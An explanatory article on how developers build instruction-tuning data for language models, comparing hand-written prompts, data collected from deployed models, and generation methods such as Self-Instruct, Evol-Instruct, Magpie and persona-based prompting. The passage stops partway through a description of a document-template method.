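# Generating Diverse Instruction Data Automatically and Collecting It from Deployed Models

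## What is instruction data, and why does it matter which tasks it covers?

Instruction data are examples that developers use to train a language model to do what people ask of it. Each example pairs a request with a good response or a way of scoring the model's response. People ask for far more kinds of tasks than any team of writers can think up, so developers also have a model write new tasks, or collect requests and reactions from people who already use a model. With either method, repeated rounds of training can move the model's behaviour away from what its developers intended or shrink the range of tasks it handles well.

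### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model starts with pretraining. Developers feed it a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result, called a pretrained or base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question about baby names with five more questions about baby names, since a web page could do the same. Users of GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, learned to write their prompts as unfinished documents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces typical prompts, including one with a heading about baby names for a boy and a numbered list with two names filled in and the third left blank.

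Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to get from there to a model that answers. Developers gather pairs of requests and good responses and carry on with next-token prediction, now on these pairs; *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for finding out which texts a model trained on, defines the method in those terms. For a request *x* and a response with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training lowers the sum

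−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

which makes each token of the good response more probable, given the request and the tokens before it.

Reinforcement learning needs no example response. The model writes its own answers to a request, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same request, and training favours those that beat the group's average. (If all of them get the same score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that request.) Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the general aim as maximising the expected value of

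*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [ *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*ref(*y* | *x*) ]

Here *r* is the score, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, *π*ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and *β* sets how strongly the second term penalizes moving away from that reference. Without this penalty, training can push the model towards bad answers that score well. The expected value is an average over both answers and requests, so someone has to choose which requests to include.

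For some tasks a short program can do the scoring, for instance by checking the result of a sum. Many tasks allow no such check. The developers of Trinity Large, an open model, describe the usual compromise in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026): they prefer objective checks, and fall back on a learned reward model where a prompt has no clear right answer. A reward model comes from preference data, which are records of someone comparing responses to the same request and picking the better one. If *y*₁ is the preferred response and *y*₂ the other, training the reward model lowers

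−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *σ* turns the difference between two scores into a probability. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on doing all this with one or a few graphics processors, has a handy shorthand: fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and rewards from a program teach judgment.

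### One example, taken apart

Here is a complete, if tiny, piece of instruction data.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | List the towns named in the text below in alphabetical order, separated by commas. |
| Input | The bus leaves Leeds at nine, stops in York and reaches Durham before noon. |
| Response | Durham, Leeds, York |
| Scoring rule | One point if the answer is exactly "Durham, Leeds, York", otherwise none. |

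Supervised fine-tuning uses the request, the input and the response, while reinforcement learning uses the scoring rule instead of the response. To turn the same task into preference data, a developer would add a worse response (say, the towns in the order of the bus route) and a note of which response is better. Many requests have no separate input, and the distinction between request and input is loose. In *Self-Instruct*, which describes an early method for having a model write its own tasks, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out that "write an essay about school safety" can be one request, or a general request for an essay with "school safety" as its input.

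A model can produce any of the four parts: the request, the invented bus, the answer and the scoring rule. Mistakes in some parts do more harm than in others. A silly request wastes a little training, while a wrong scoring rule rewards the wrong answer every time the task comes up.

Developers can also reuse one part of a dataset and replace the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, tried reinforcement learning with only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. The model in training wrote the responses, and an existing reward model scored them. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, most visibly coding. The reward model may have contributed to the damage, but the original responses and labels could not have, because the training did not use them.

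### Prompt distribution and coverage

A model's prompt distribution is the mix of requests it receives and how often each kind occurs. The distribution in training may not match the one in use. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort prompts that customers sent to OpenAI around 2021 into ten categories. Writing new text, such as an advertisement or a short story, made up 45.6% of the prompts, open questions 12.4%, and brainstorming 11.2%. Summarization made up only 4.2%, and extraction, the category of the bus example, 1.9%.

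A dataset's coverage is the share of request types it includes, out of all those the model should handle. The number of examples of each type doesn't matter, so a million requests for summaries and one for a complaint letter cover two types. Coverage also depends on how narrowly the types are defined. For example, OpenAI's scheme has a single "rewriting" category that includes both translating a text into Spanish and making a stiff text more light-hearted.

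Suppose developers fine-tune a model only on summaries and translations. A user then pastes in three emails from a shop that refuses to take back a broken kettle, and asks the model to negotiate a refund. In training, a long pasted text always led to a summary or a translation, so the model may just summarize the dispute, which wouldn't help the user. It might instead draft a complaint letter, since pretraining text contains many of them. But negotiating requires decisions that neither training task involved, such as what to demand first and whether to settle for a voucher. Reinforcement learning on the same two tasks would leave the same gap. No answer to a refund request would ever be scored, and habits that scored well in summaries, like adding nothing that is absent from the source, would carry over to a letter that needs new arguments.

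A model can sometimes handle tasks that its instruction data barely covers. InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained from GPT-3, could summarize computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Their paper also has the best early evidence that the choice of tasks matters. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language-processing datasets as instructions. They compared these models and InstructGPT with a baseline, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 prompts with human-written responses. On customers' prompts, people preferred the FLAN model's output to the baseline's 29.8% of the time, the T0 model's 26.8% of the time, and InstructGPT's 73.4% of the time.

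They think a million examples did worse than thirteen thousand because of the tasks each set covered. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, against some 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Coverage is probably a large part of the explanation, but the two sets differed in other ways too. The contractors' responses differed in style from dataset labels, and many of the baseline's examples were written to suit uses that customers had described.

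### Why people cannot write enough tasks

Most of those thirteen thousand prompts were written by hand, and the most obvious reason developers don't commission more is cost. Wang and colleagues note that the work takes creativity to come up with a new task and expertise to write its solution, and few people have both in every subject. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that the marginal cost of large expert-made datasets climbs quickly. OpenAI's count of hand-written prompts also overstates how much people wrote, because the team built several training examples from one instruction by shuffling the sample questions and answers that went with it.

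Instruction data is also limited by its writers' imagination. Wang and colleagues observe that people inventing tasks for a language model mostly produce well-known ones from language-processing research. OpenAI told its contractors to keep their tasks diverse, but it also gave them uses that customers had described when applying for access, which suggests it didn't think the instruction alone was enough.

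The tasks people bring to a model also change over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The mix changed because new users wanted different things, while individual users hardly changed their habits. Someone writing tasks in April could not have asked those new users what they wanted.

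*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested how much an outdated or otherwise mismatched mix of training prompts hurts a model. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. Small open models were fine-tuned on prompts from one period, user group or place, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of models whose training prompts matched the test. The reported "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons the mismatched models lost, not a 73% drop in quality, and it averages very different results. Models trained on older prompts did modestly worse than the matched models, losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%. Models trained on prompts from a different user group or place lost about 88% and won 1 or 2%.

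Some of that second gap may come from the design. In the test over time, the rival model also trained on data from all earlier months, so its training data resembled the older model's. In the other tests, the two models' data came from separate groups or places. Heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so a rival trained on one copy would do well on the next. The results do support the narrower claim that prompts from one set of people, such as a few dozen contractors, are a poor substitute for prompts from another.

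### How InstructGPT got its prompts

OpenAI faced these problems early, and its solution is still in use. It needed requests phrased as instructions, but people seldom sent those to GPT-3 because it was bad at following them. So contractors wrote the first batch. OpenAI trained a model on it and released that model for testing; OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates the release to January 2021. People then had a reason to send instructions, and OpenAI used those instructions as training prompts for the next model, after notifying users that it might. The table gives the number of training prompts from each source.

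| Training step | Written by contractors | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The customers supplied only the requests. Contractors wrote the example responses for fine-tuning and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt to train the reward model. OpenAI also removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each organization at about 200, so that one customer could not fill the dataset with a single kind of task. People preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

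### Generating tasks or collecting them

One remedy is to collect tasks from people's use of a model, as InstructGPT did. The other is to have a model, called the generator, write them. Large developers now do both. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, says that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. It also lists examples generated by other models, including some for instruction following and for domains where data are scarce. Developers still use paid human work too. OpenAI had experienced professionals create data on real office tasks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions both workers who choose between responses and synthetic data from other models.

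Generating instructions with a model and collecting them from users leave different gaps, because the first covers only tasks the model comes up with and the second only what users happen to ask. A model can need detailed guidance to generate realistic, varied prompts. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), the generator is told that every prompt "must read like a real message a person would actually send". It also has to plan beforehand how its examples will differ in topic, length and tone, and to avoid anything that looks templated or contrived. Real users follow no such instructions, and some type only "Hi". OpenAI's contractors marked 7.9% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous, and a generator told to write good examples is unlikely to produce prompts like those.

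A generator, on the other hand, can write a thousand refund disputes as soon as a developer thinks of refunds. A developer who relies on users has to wait until one of them believes a chatbot could win such a dispute, and GPT-3's users mostly hadn't believed it could follow an instruction. The data also depends on who uses the model. WildChat offered free access through Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that the collection contained many expert users and, in its later months, many automated requests in identical templates. They warn against treating it as representative of how people in general use such models.

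## How can a model write new tasks from a few examples, or from none?

Since a base model like GPT-3 continues any text, it can continue a list of tasks. If a prompt lists eight tasks and stops, GPT-3 will usually add a ninth. Self-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, repeats this step to generate tens of thousands of tasks, then trains GPT-3 on them. Later methods start from fewer examples, from tasks that already exist, or from no examples.

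### Self-Instruct, step by step

The loop starts from a pool of 175 seed tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. Each has an instruction and one worked example (an output, plus an input if the task needs one). One pass goes like this:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool and lists them in a prompt. Six come from the seed tasks and two from tasks that the generator wrote in earlier passes.
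2. The generator, here GPT-3, continues the list with new instructions.
3. The generator labels each new instruction as a classification task or not, where classification means choosing from a small set of possible answers. The prompt for this step includes 12 seed instructions that are classification tasks and 19 that aren't.
4. For an ordinary task, the generator writes an input and then the output. For a classification task, it starts with the possible answers and writes an input to fit each one.
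5. A program deletes any instruction that overlaps too much with one already in the pool, and any with words like "images" or "graphs", since GPT-3 handles only text. It also deletes repeated examples, and examples that pair the same input with different outputs.
6. Whatever survives joins the pool, where later passes can draw on it.

For classification tasks, GPT-3 writes the answer before the input, because it favored one answer when it wrote the inputs first. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote sentences without any. A model trained on those examples could do well by always replying that the sentence is fine. When GPT-3 starts from the answer "contains an error", it has to write a faulty sentence to match.

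### What the overlap filter catches

The filter in step 5 uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how much two texts share. It rests on their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is

2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

which is 0 for texts with no word in common and 1 for identical ones. Self-Instruct keeps a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool.

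Suppose the pool contains "Write a letter asking the shop for a refund", which has nine words, and the generator proposes two more instructions.

| New instruction | Words | Longest common subsequence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a letter from the shop refusing a refund | 9 | write, a, letter, the, shop, a, refund (7 words) | 14/18 = 0.78 | Deleted |
| Draft a message to get my money back from a store | 11 | a, a (2 words) | 4/20 = 0.20 | Kept |

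The filter wrongly deletes the shop's refusal, which is the opposite task, and keeps the customer's request, which is the same task in other words. It does keep near-copies out of the pool without a second model. But even if every pair of instructions passes the test, the pool can still contain the same request a dozen times in different wording.

The same weakness affects the evidence that Self-Instruct's tasks are new. Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with its most similar seed task, and more than half had a similarity score below 0.3. The request for money back would also score below 0.3.

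### What GPT-3 learned from its own tasks

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were right in 54%.

GPT-3 improved anyway. On 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language-processing tasks with written instructions, its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, a gain of 33 points. InstructGPT-001, an early version fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. (The score is ROUGE-L again, this time between the model's answer and a reference answer.)

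The 33-point gain overstates how good the method was. The original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, so any training that taught it to give one short answer would have helped a lot. T5-LM, an untuned model with a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7. A better comparison is GPT-3 fine-tuned on a sample of T0, the public collection that did so badly on OpenAI's customer prompts. It scored 37.9, so on this benchmark the generated tasks were slightly more useful than a collection that had taken people much work to build.

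The often-quoted result that the Self-Instruct model scored 5 points below InstructGPT-001 comes from another test. Members of the team wrote 252 tasks around practical uses such as email and social media, and graded the answers themselves. The 5-point gap counts answers with minor faults as acceptable, and by that measure the model was also far ahead of the GPT-3 versions trained on public datasets. OpenAI's next two InstructGPT models were already better.

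A model can learn from its own examples even when nearly half of them contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues suspect that a large model already knows most of what it needs from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly gets it to treat a request as something to carry out. A wrong answer in the right form can still teach that, though it can't teach the model facts or skills it lacks. The team expected the largest gains on tasks that are common in pretraining text.

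### Fifteen examples instead of 175

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2023) used only fifteen examples, arranged in five fixed prompts of three. Each prompt shows a model three tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the model writes a fourth, with an instruction, an input and any constraint on the answer (such as "True" or "False" only). The model samples this part with more randomness to make the tasks varied. It then writes the output by taking the most probable token at every step, because the output should be correct rather than original.

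This gave 68,478 triplets of instruction, input and output, and the team used 64,000 of them for training. The filters removed exact duplicates, copies of the three examples and tasks with a missing part, but did not limit overlap. When the team checked 200 triplets by hand, 56.5% were correct, about the same as for Self-Instruct, and wrong outputs were again the most common fault.

The team also had the generator rephrase each instruction, which brought the total to about 240,000 examples. One demonstration it was given turns a plain request for a summary into a remark about a college roommate asking what an article meant. Rephrasing adds no new tasks, but it prepares a model for people who don't phrase requests like a textbook.

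An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the generated data did about as well overall as one trained on the human-written examples in Super-NaturalInstructions. On two benchmarks with less conventional tasks, it scored higher, by 18 points on BIG-bench Hard and 16 on LMentry. The "(almost) no human labor" in the paper's subtitle applies to collecting the data but not to building the generator, text-davinci-002, a later InstructGPT model that OpenAI trained partly on contractors' work.

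### Rewriting tasks to make them harder

Both of these methods tend to produce short, simple tasks. Self-Instruct's instructions average 16 words and its outputs 19. Evol-Instruct, the method in *WizardLM* (2023), has a model rewrite tasks like these over several rounds. Yang and colleagues group it with Self-Instruct as "seed expansion" because both grow a large set of tasks from a small one.

In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for every task. Five make the task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth is for writing a new task in the same field that is "even more rare". Adding a constraint to the refund letter task could give "Write a letter asking the shop for a refund, in under 150 words and without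 mentioning that you have lost the receipt". The sixth prompt might give the task of writing a letter that asks an auction house to cancel the sale of a clock. Most of the prompts limit a rewrite to 10 or 20 extra words, because a set of only extremely complex tasks would make the trained model worse at other requests.

The method uses four rough tests to catch failed rewrites. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, or if it copies wording from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt". It also fails if the answer consists only of punctuation and filler words, or if the answer is under 80 words and includes "sorry", which suggests that the model couldn't do the task. The original then goes back into the pool for another try in the next round.

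The team started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 tasks that Stanford researchers had made with Self-Instruct, and used ChatGPT to expand it to about 250,000 tasks over four rounds. These rounds mostly changed the tasks' difficulty. Each task had a one in six chance per round of being given the prompt that changes the subject, so it had a (5/6)⁴, or 48%, chance of never being given that prompt.

To test the result, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model, on 70,000 of these tasks to make WizardLM. They compared it mainly with Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Ten annotators ranked the answers without knowing which model wrote them. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test set the team had built to include many hard tasks, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test set. ChatGPT wrote the answers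 in both training sets, so the difference in results probably comes largely from the requests.

The annotators even preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT on the hardest tasks, by 42.9% to 35.0%, although WizardLM is a small model that had learned from ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4, as a second judge, preferred ChatGPT on those tasks. *WizardLM* partly attributes the disagreement to people's liking for tidy formatting. The whole test set had only 218 tasks, so the result for the hardest ones is based on few examples.

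### Starting from an empty user turn

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. Normally a person writes the request and the model writes only the answer. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. The models then wrote a request, because that is what follows the marker in the layout. *Magpie* then closed the turn and had the same model answer its own request.

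Magpie needs no seed tasks and no prompt about what to write. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote three million requests in about an hour and a half on four GPUs, then took another 50 hours to answer them. The 70-billion-parameter model produced a million more pairs of requests and answers. Renting the hardware would have cost about $0.12 per thousand examples for the small model and $1.10 for the large one.

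These requests still come indirectly from people. Meta trained Llama 3 on unreleased instruction data, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has memorized how such requests are distributed. More than half of the large model's requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A developer who wants a different mix can add a line before the user's turn saying, for example, that the chatbot is for mathematics or for Chinese speakers.

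The team fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 filtered examples from the large model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and the score corrects for length, the fine-tuned model won 25.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's chat version, trained on more than ten million examples, won 22.9%. But the Magpie model got only 48% on a test of school mathematics, against 72% for Meta's, and few of the requests it was trained on had been about reasoning. Adding 150,000 examples on mathematics, code and reasoning raised its score to 63%.

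### Why the output repeats itself

The generator's new tasks resemble its seed tasks because it continues a list in the same style, and in Self-Instruct six of the eight entries always come from the same 175 tasks. Xu and colleagues had the small Llama 3 chat model produce 100,000 examples with each method, then trained a copy of the same base model on each set. The model trained on Magpie data won 20.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to the seeds, whose patterns dominated the Self-Instruct instructions. Some of the gap may instead come from the answers, since Self-Instruct's worked examples encourage short answers, while Magpie's answers are ordinary chat replies.

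Fixed prompts still leave room for varied tasks. Honovich and colleagues sorted their 200 hand-checked triplets by task and found 117 different tasks, 85 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing rule estimates that the chance of the next example bringing a new task is roughly the share of examples whose task has occurred once. Here that is 85/200, or 43%, which is impressive for five fixed prompts. However, this estimate applies only to the 201st triplet, and the rate would have fallen long before the 64,000th.

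It falls because a generator produces requests in proportion to their probability, and removing the seeds doesn't change that. Suppose that a chat model given an empty user turn generates a recipe request once in a hundred samples and a refund dispute once in a million. Three million samples would then contain about 30,000 recipe requests and three refund disputes. A request with a probability of one in a hundred million would have a 3% chance of appearing. More sampling mostly adds more of the common requests. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of unfiltered examples from the small model from 300,000 to three million, the win rate rose from 22.0% to 23.0%.

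Developers can make these odds more even by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If one token is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, the ratio at temperature *T* is 9^(1/*T*), which is 81 at 0.5 and about 6 at 1.2. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, both those that begin interesting requests and those that begin nonsense. In the Magpie experiments, temperatures up to 1.2 made the requests more varied and more difficult, but slightly worse on average.

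Developers sometimes deliberately keep new tasks close to the seed examples. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts its seed prompts into eight categories and never combines seeds from different categories in one prompt, because putting a storytelling task next to a coding task can lead to an unnatural hybrid. The resulting tasks make more sense but stay closer to what the seeds already cover.

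### What the methods add to current models

Recent base models need less help than GPT-3 did. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, separately on many public datasets, using up to 230,000 examples from each. The untuned model averaged 50.7 over 16 benchmarks. Evol-Instruct data raised the average to 51.0 and Magpie data raised it to 54.6, while Alibaba's own chat version scored 60.7. Both datasets improved instruction following but hardly changed scores on world knowledge. Writing got much better with Magpie and slightly worse with Evol-Instruct. These differences can't be attributed to the requests alone, because different models wrote the answers, and those for Evol-Instruct came from the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

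The original recipe, Self-Instruct, helps even less with models already trained to follow instructions. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three small models of this kind in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, and it raised their average scores by half a point or less.

Newer versions of the recipe do better because the generator reasons before it writes. In CoT-Self-Instruct, it analyzes two seed tasks and plans before writing a new one. If the new task is a question with a checkable answer, the generator also solves it step by step. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the generator and trained the base version of the same model by reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

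| Training questions | Target answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.1% |
| 893 curated questions (the seeds) | Solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model | 44.6% |
| 5,000 from Self-Instruct | Written directly | 42.7% |
| 5,000 from Self-Instruct | Worked out step by step | 49.5% |
| 5,000 from CoT-Self-Instruct | Worked out step by step | 53.0% |
| 2,926 of the previous row, filtered | Worked out step by step | 57.2% |

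Plain Self-Instruct did worse than the seeds it started from. Better answers to the same kind of question added 6.8 points, about twice as much as planning the questions added afterwards. The target answers matter so much because solutions are scored against them, and the filter in the last row is meant to catch wrong targets. The model solves each question several times, and the filter removes the question if the most common solution differs from the target.

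An experiment with open-ended requests better isolates the effect of the requests, since the model in training wrote all the answers and one reward model chose between them. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started with an average win rate of 27.1 on two chat benchmarks. Training on real prompts from WildChat raised it to 46.8, plain Self-Instruct to 47.4 and CoT-Self-Instruct to 53.9. Yu and colleagues then filtered out prompts that tended to get bad answers. This raised the score for real prompts the most, to 50.7, which was above plain Self-Instruct at 49.1 but still below CoT-Self-Instruct at 54.7. The generated prompts still depended on users, because their seeds were 4,000 good prompts from WildChat.

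*Autodata* (2026) uses an agent that writes, tests and revises tasks as a human data scientist would. Its main version, Agentic Self-Instruct, beat older ways of generating data on computer science research, legal reasoning and mathematics. The agent can also be trained to produce better data. Each task takes far more computation than having GPT-3 add one to a list, but that is reasonable if GPT-3's next task would probably repeat a common kind, such as writing a recipe.

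## How can topics, personas and documents lead to tasks the model would not propose?

A model that almost never writes a refund dispute on its own will write one if the prompt mentions a shop that won't take back a kettle. Several methods use this by having a program pick a condition from an outside source before the generator writes a task that fits it. The condition may be a topic, a persona (a short description of a person), a web page, or a line from a written specification of how the model should behave.

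The chance of getting a task *t* is then

*p*(*t*) = Σ *q*(*c*) *p*(*t* | *c*)

where *q*(*c*) is how often the program picks condition *c*, and *p*(*t* | *c*) is the chance that the generator writes *t* under that condition. The developer sets *q*, so only the second factor still depends on the model's habits. Suppose a list of 10,000 topics includes one on returning faulty goods, the program picks all topics equally often, and half of the tasks under that topic are refund disputes. Disputes then make up one task in 20,000. With the one-in-a-million odds assumed earlier for an empty user turn, three million samples contained three disputes, and now they contain 150. If the topic is missing from the list, the gain disappears.

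Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* that a billion different tasks need a billion different prompts, because without random sampling a generator gives one output per prompt. They also think nobody can write a complete list of topics, except for a narrow field such as mathematics.

### Topic lists for one field at a time

In *DS²-Instruct*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) accept that restriction and have a model write the list. The only input is a description of the task, such as answering multiple-choice questions from an exam for financial analysts. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first lists 50 core keywords. In each of 100 rounds, it is given a random sample of the keywords so far and adds five concepts that a learner would need to know before those in the sample and five that build on them. The result is at most 1,050 keywords.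 A search program then uses them to find passages in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the generator picks out relevant terms missing from the list.

The method combines each keyword with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. In logic, one question at the lowest level is to define satisfiability, and one at the third level is to work out what follows from two statements about a computer system. A thousand keywords would allow 6,000 combinations. The method also pairs keywords at the four middle levels, which would allow about two million more.

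To filter the questions, the generator answers each one five times. A program keeps the question if at least three of the five final answers agree, and uses the majority answer for training. This needs no answer key, but it lets through questions that the generator gets wrong every time. It also needs answers that a program can compare, which leaves little room for questions that ask the model to create something. One question at the "creating" level asks for a puzzle about whether two events are causally linked, but then supplies the story (birds fly over a town square whenever the clock strikes twelve) and four options, so the model being trained only has to pick a letter. Pairing keywords at random can also produce questions that probably nobody would ask. One published example asks how "basic set operations" and "verified observation" interact in an argument.

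Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 6,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. The rival methods used the same generator and the same number of examples. One of them, InstructMix, writes tasks around random combinations of skills. The table shows average scores across the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Self-Instruct | InstructMix | DS²-Instruct |
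|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.7 | 20.3 | 30.3 | 37.8 |

The large gains in the lower two rows, like GPT-3's gain from Self-Instruct, probably come partly from learning the answer format. Before training, Llama scored 9.8% on the logic benchmark and 12.5% on the graduate science questions. Both offer four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and a much lower score mostly reflects answers in the wrong form. Qwen already answered in the right form before training. It gained six points over no training and about two over InstructMix, and its science score barely changed (26.32% before, 26.35% after).

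The keyword list made the questions more varied. For school mathematics, the DS²-Instruct questions contained 1,855 different combinations of a main verb and its object, compared with 117 for Self-Instruct, whose questions repeatedly used verbs like "calculate" and "solve".

### A billion invented users

Ge and colleagues used personas as conditions that work in any field. They gave a model web pages and prompted it to describe who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. Guidelines on injections for children produced a paediatric nurse, and a poll about mobile games produced a gaming enthusiast. Since some people leave few traces on the web, the researchers also prompted the model to generate people close to each persona. The nurse led to a chronically ill child, and a shelter worker could lead to a beggar. After six rounds of this and the removal of near-copies, the collection,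 called Persona Hub, held 1,015,863,523 personas.

A developer can add a persona to almost any prompt for generating data. To get instructions, the developer asks the generator to guess what this person might ask an assistant to do. In the main experiment, though, GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million mathematics problems, each from a prompt with a different persona, and GPT-4o solved them. Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on 1.07 million of the results, scored 64.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.6% for Alibaba's own chat version of the model. That was an impressive score for such a small model in 2024. But the experiment had no control group of problems written without personas, and a much stronger model wrote the solutions, so we can't tell from the score how much the personas contributed.

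### Does a persona change the task?

Sometimes the persona changes the task completely, including the knowledge needed to answer it. In the published examples, a driver for a moving company asks how to get a grand piano down from the third floor, and a musician asks about the differences between audio filters.

With a narrower prompt, the persona may change only the story around a problem. When asked for a geometry problem suited to a linguist interested in social interaction, the generator wrote about a linguist who seats eight people at a round table ten feet wide and needs the distance between neighbours along the edge. The answer is an eighth of the circumference, whatever her profession. Ge and colleagues also found that problems from different personas became more alike when the prompt required them to be about finance and probability.

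They are more optimistic. When they used pairs of very similar personas (0.9 in semantic similarity), the resulting problems mostly had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.75, and they concluded that Persona Hub could keep data diverse even at a billion examples. But this measure compares whole texts, so it may well give a low similarity score to two problems with different stories and the same calculation.

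In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested the claim on instructions. They compared two persona-based sets with two written by people, and the persona-based sets were more repetitive on all five measures. The simplest measure is how much a compression program shrinks the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The human-written sets shrank by factors of 2.5 and 2.6, the instructions from Persona Hub by 2.8, and those from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that also uses Persona Hub's personas, by 3.2.

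They then checked how much the detail in a persona matters. Models answered 100 creative-writing requests in the role of various personas, once with the full description and once with only its first clause, such as "a PR manager" without the remarks on press releases for influencers. The short versions gave answers about as varied as the full ones. The longer a request was, the more alike the two sets of answers became, perhaps because a detailed request leaves the persona little to decide. This second test was on answers rather than tasks, and most of the measures concern wording rather than content. Still, if the job title provides most of the variety, the useful size of Persona Hub is closer to the number of distinct job titles, which must be far below a billion.

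Newer persona collections are more detailed or even larger. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes existing personas as shallow and gives a method for generating fuller ones. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion personas, described along 1,290 dimensions, and uses them as simulated people to test surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. In a controlled study of 400 trials, agents showed or correctly suppressed their assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. So a persona can steer a model quite reliably, but acting out an assigned trait is easier than working out what that person would need help with.

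### Documents and eighteen million templates

A document supplies facts as well as a subject, and often the answer too. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, combine web documents with requests from real people, in five steps:

1. They collect about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines, chat logs and existing instruction datasets, and filter out harmful ones and any that overlap with common benchmarks.
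2. A small model turns each remaining query into a template by replacing its specifics with described blanks, as in "Give me a summary of (topic)". This gives about 18 million templates.
3. For each document, a search program finds six templates that fit, one for the text as a whole and five for successive parts of it.
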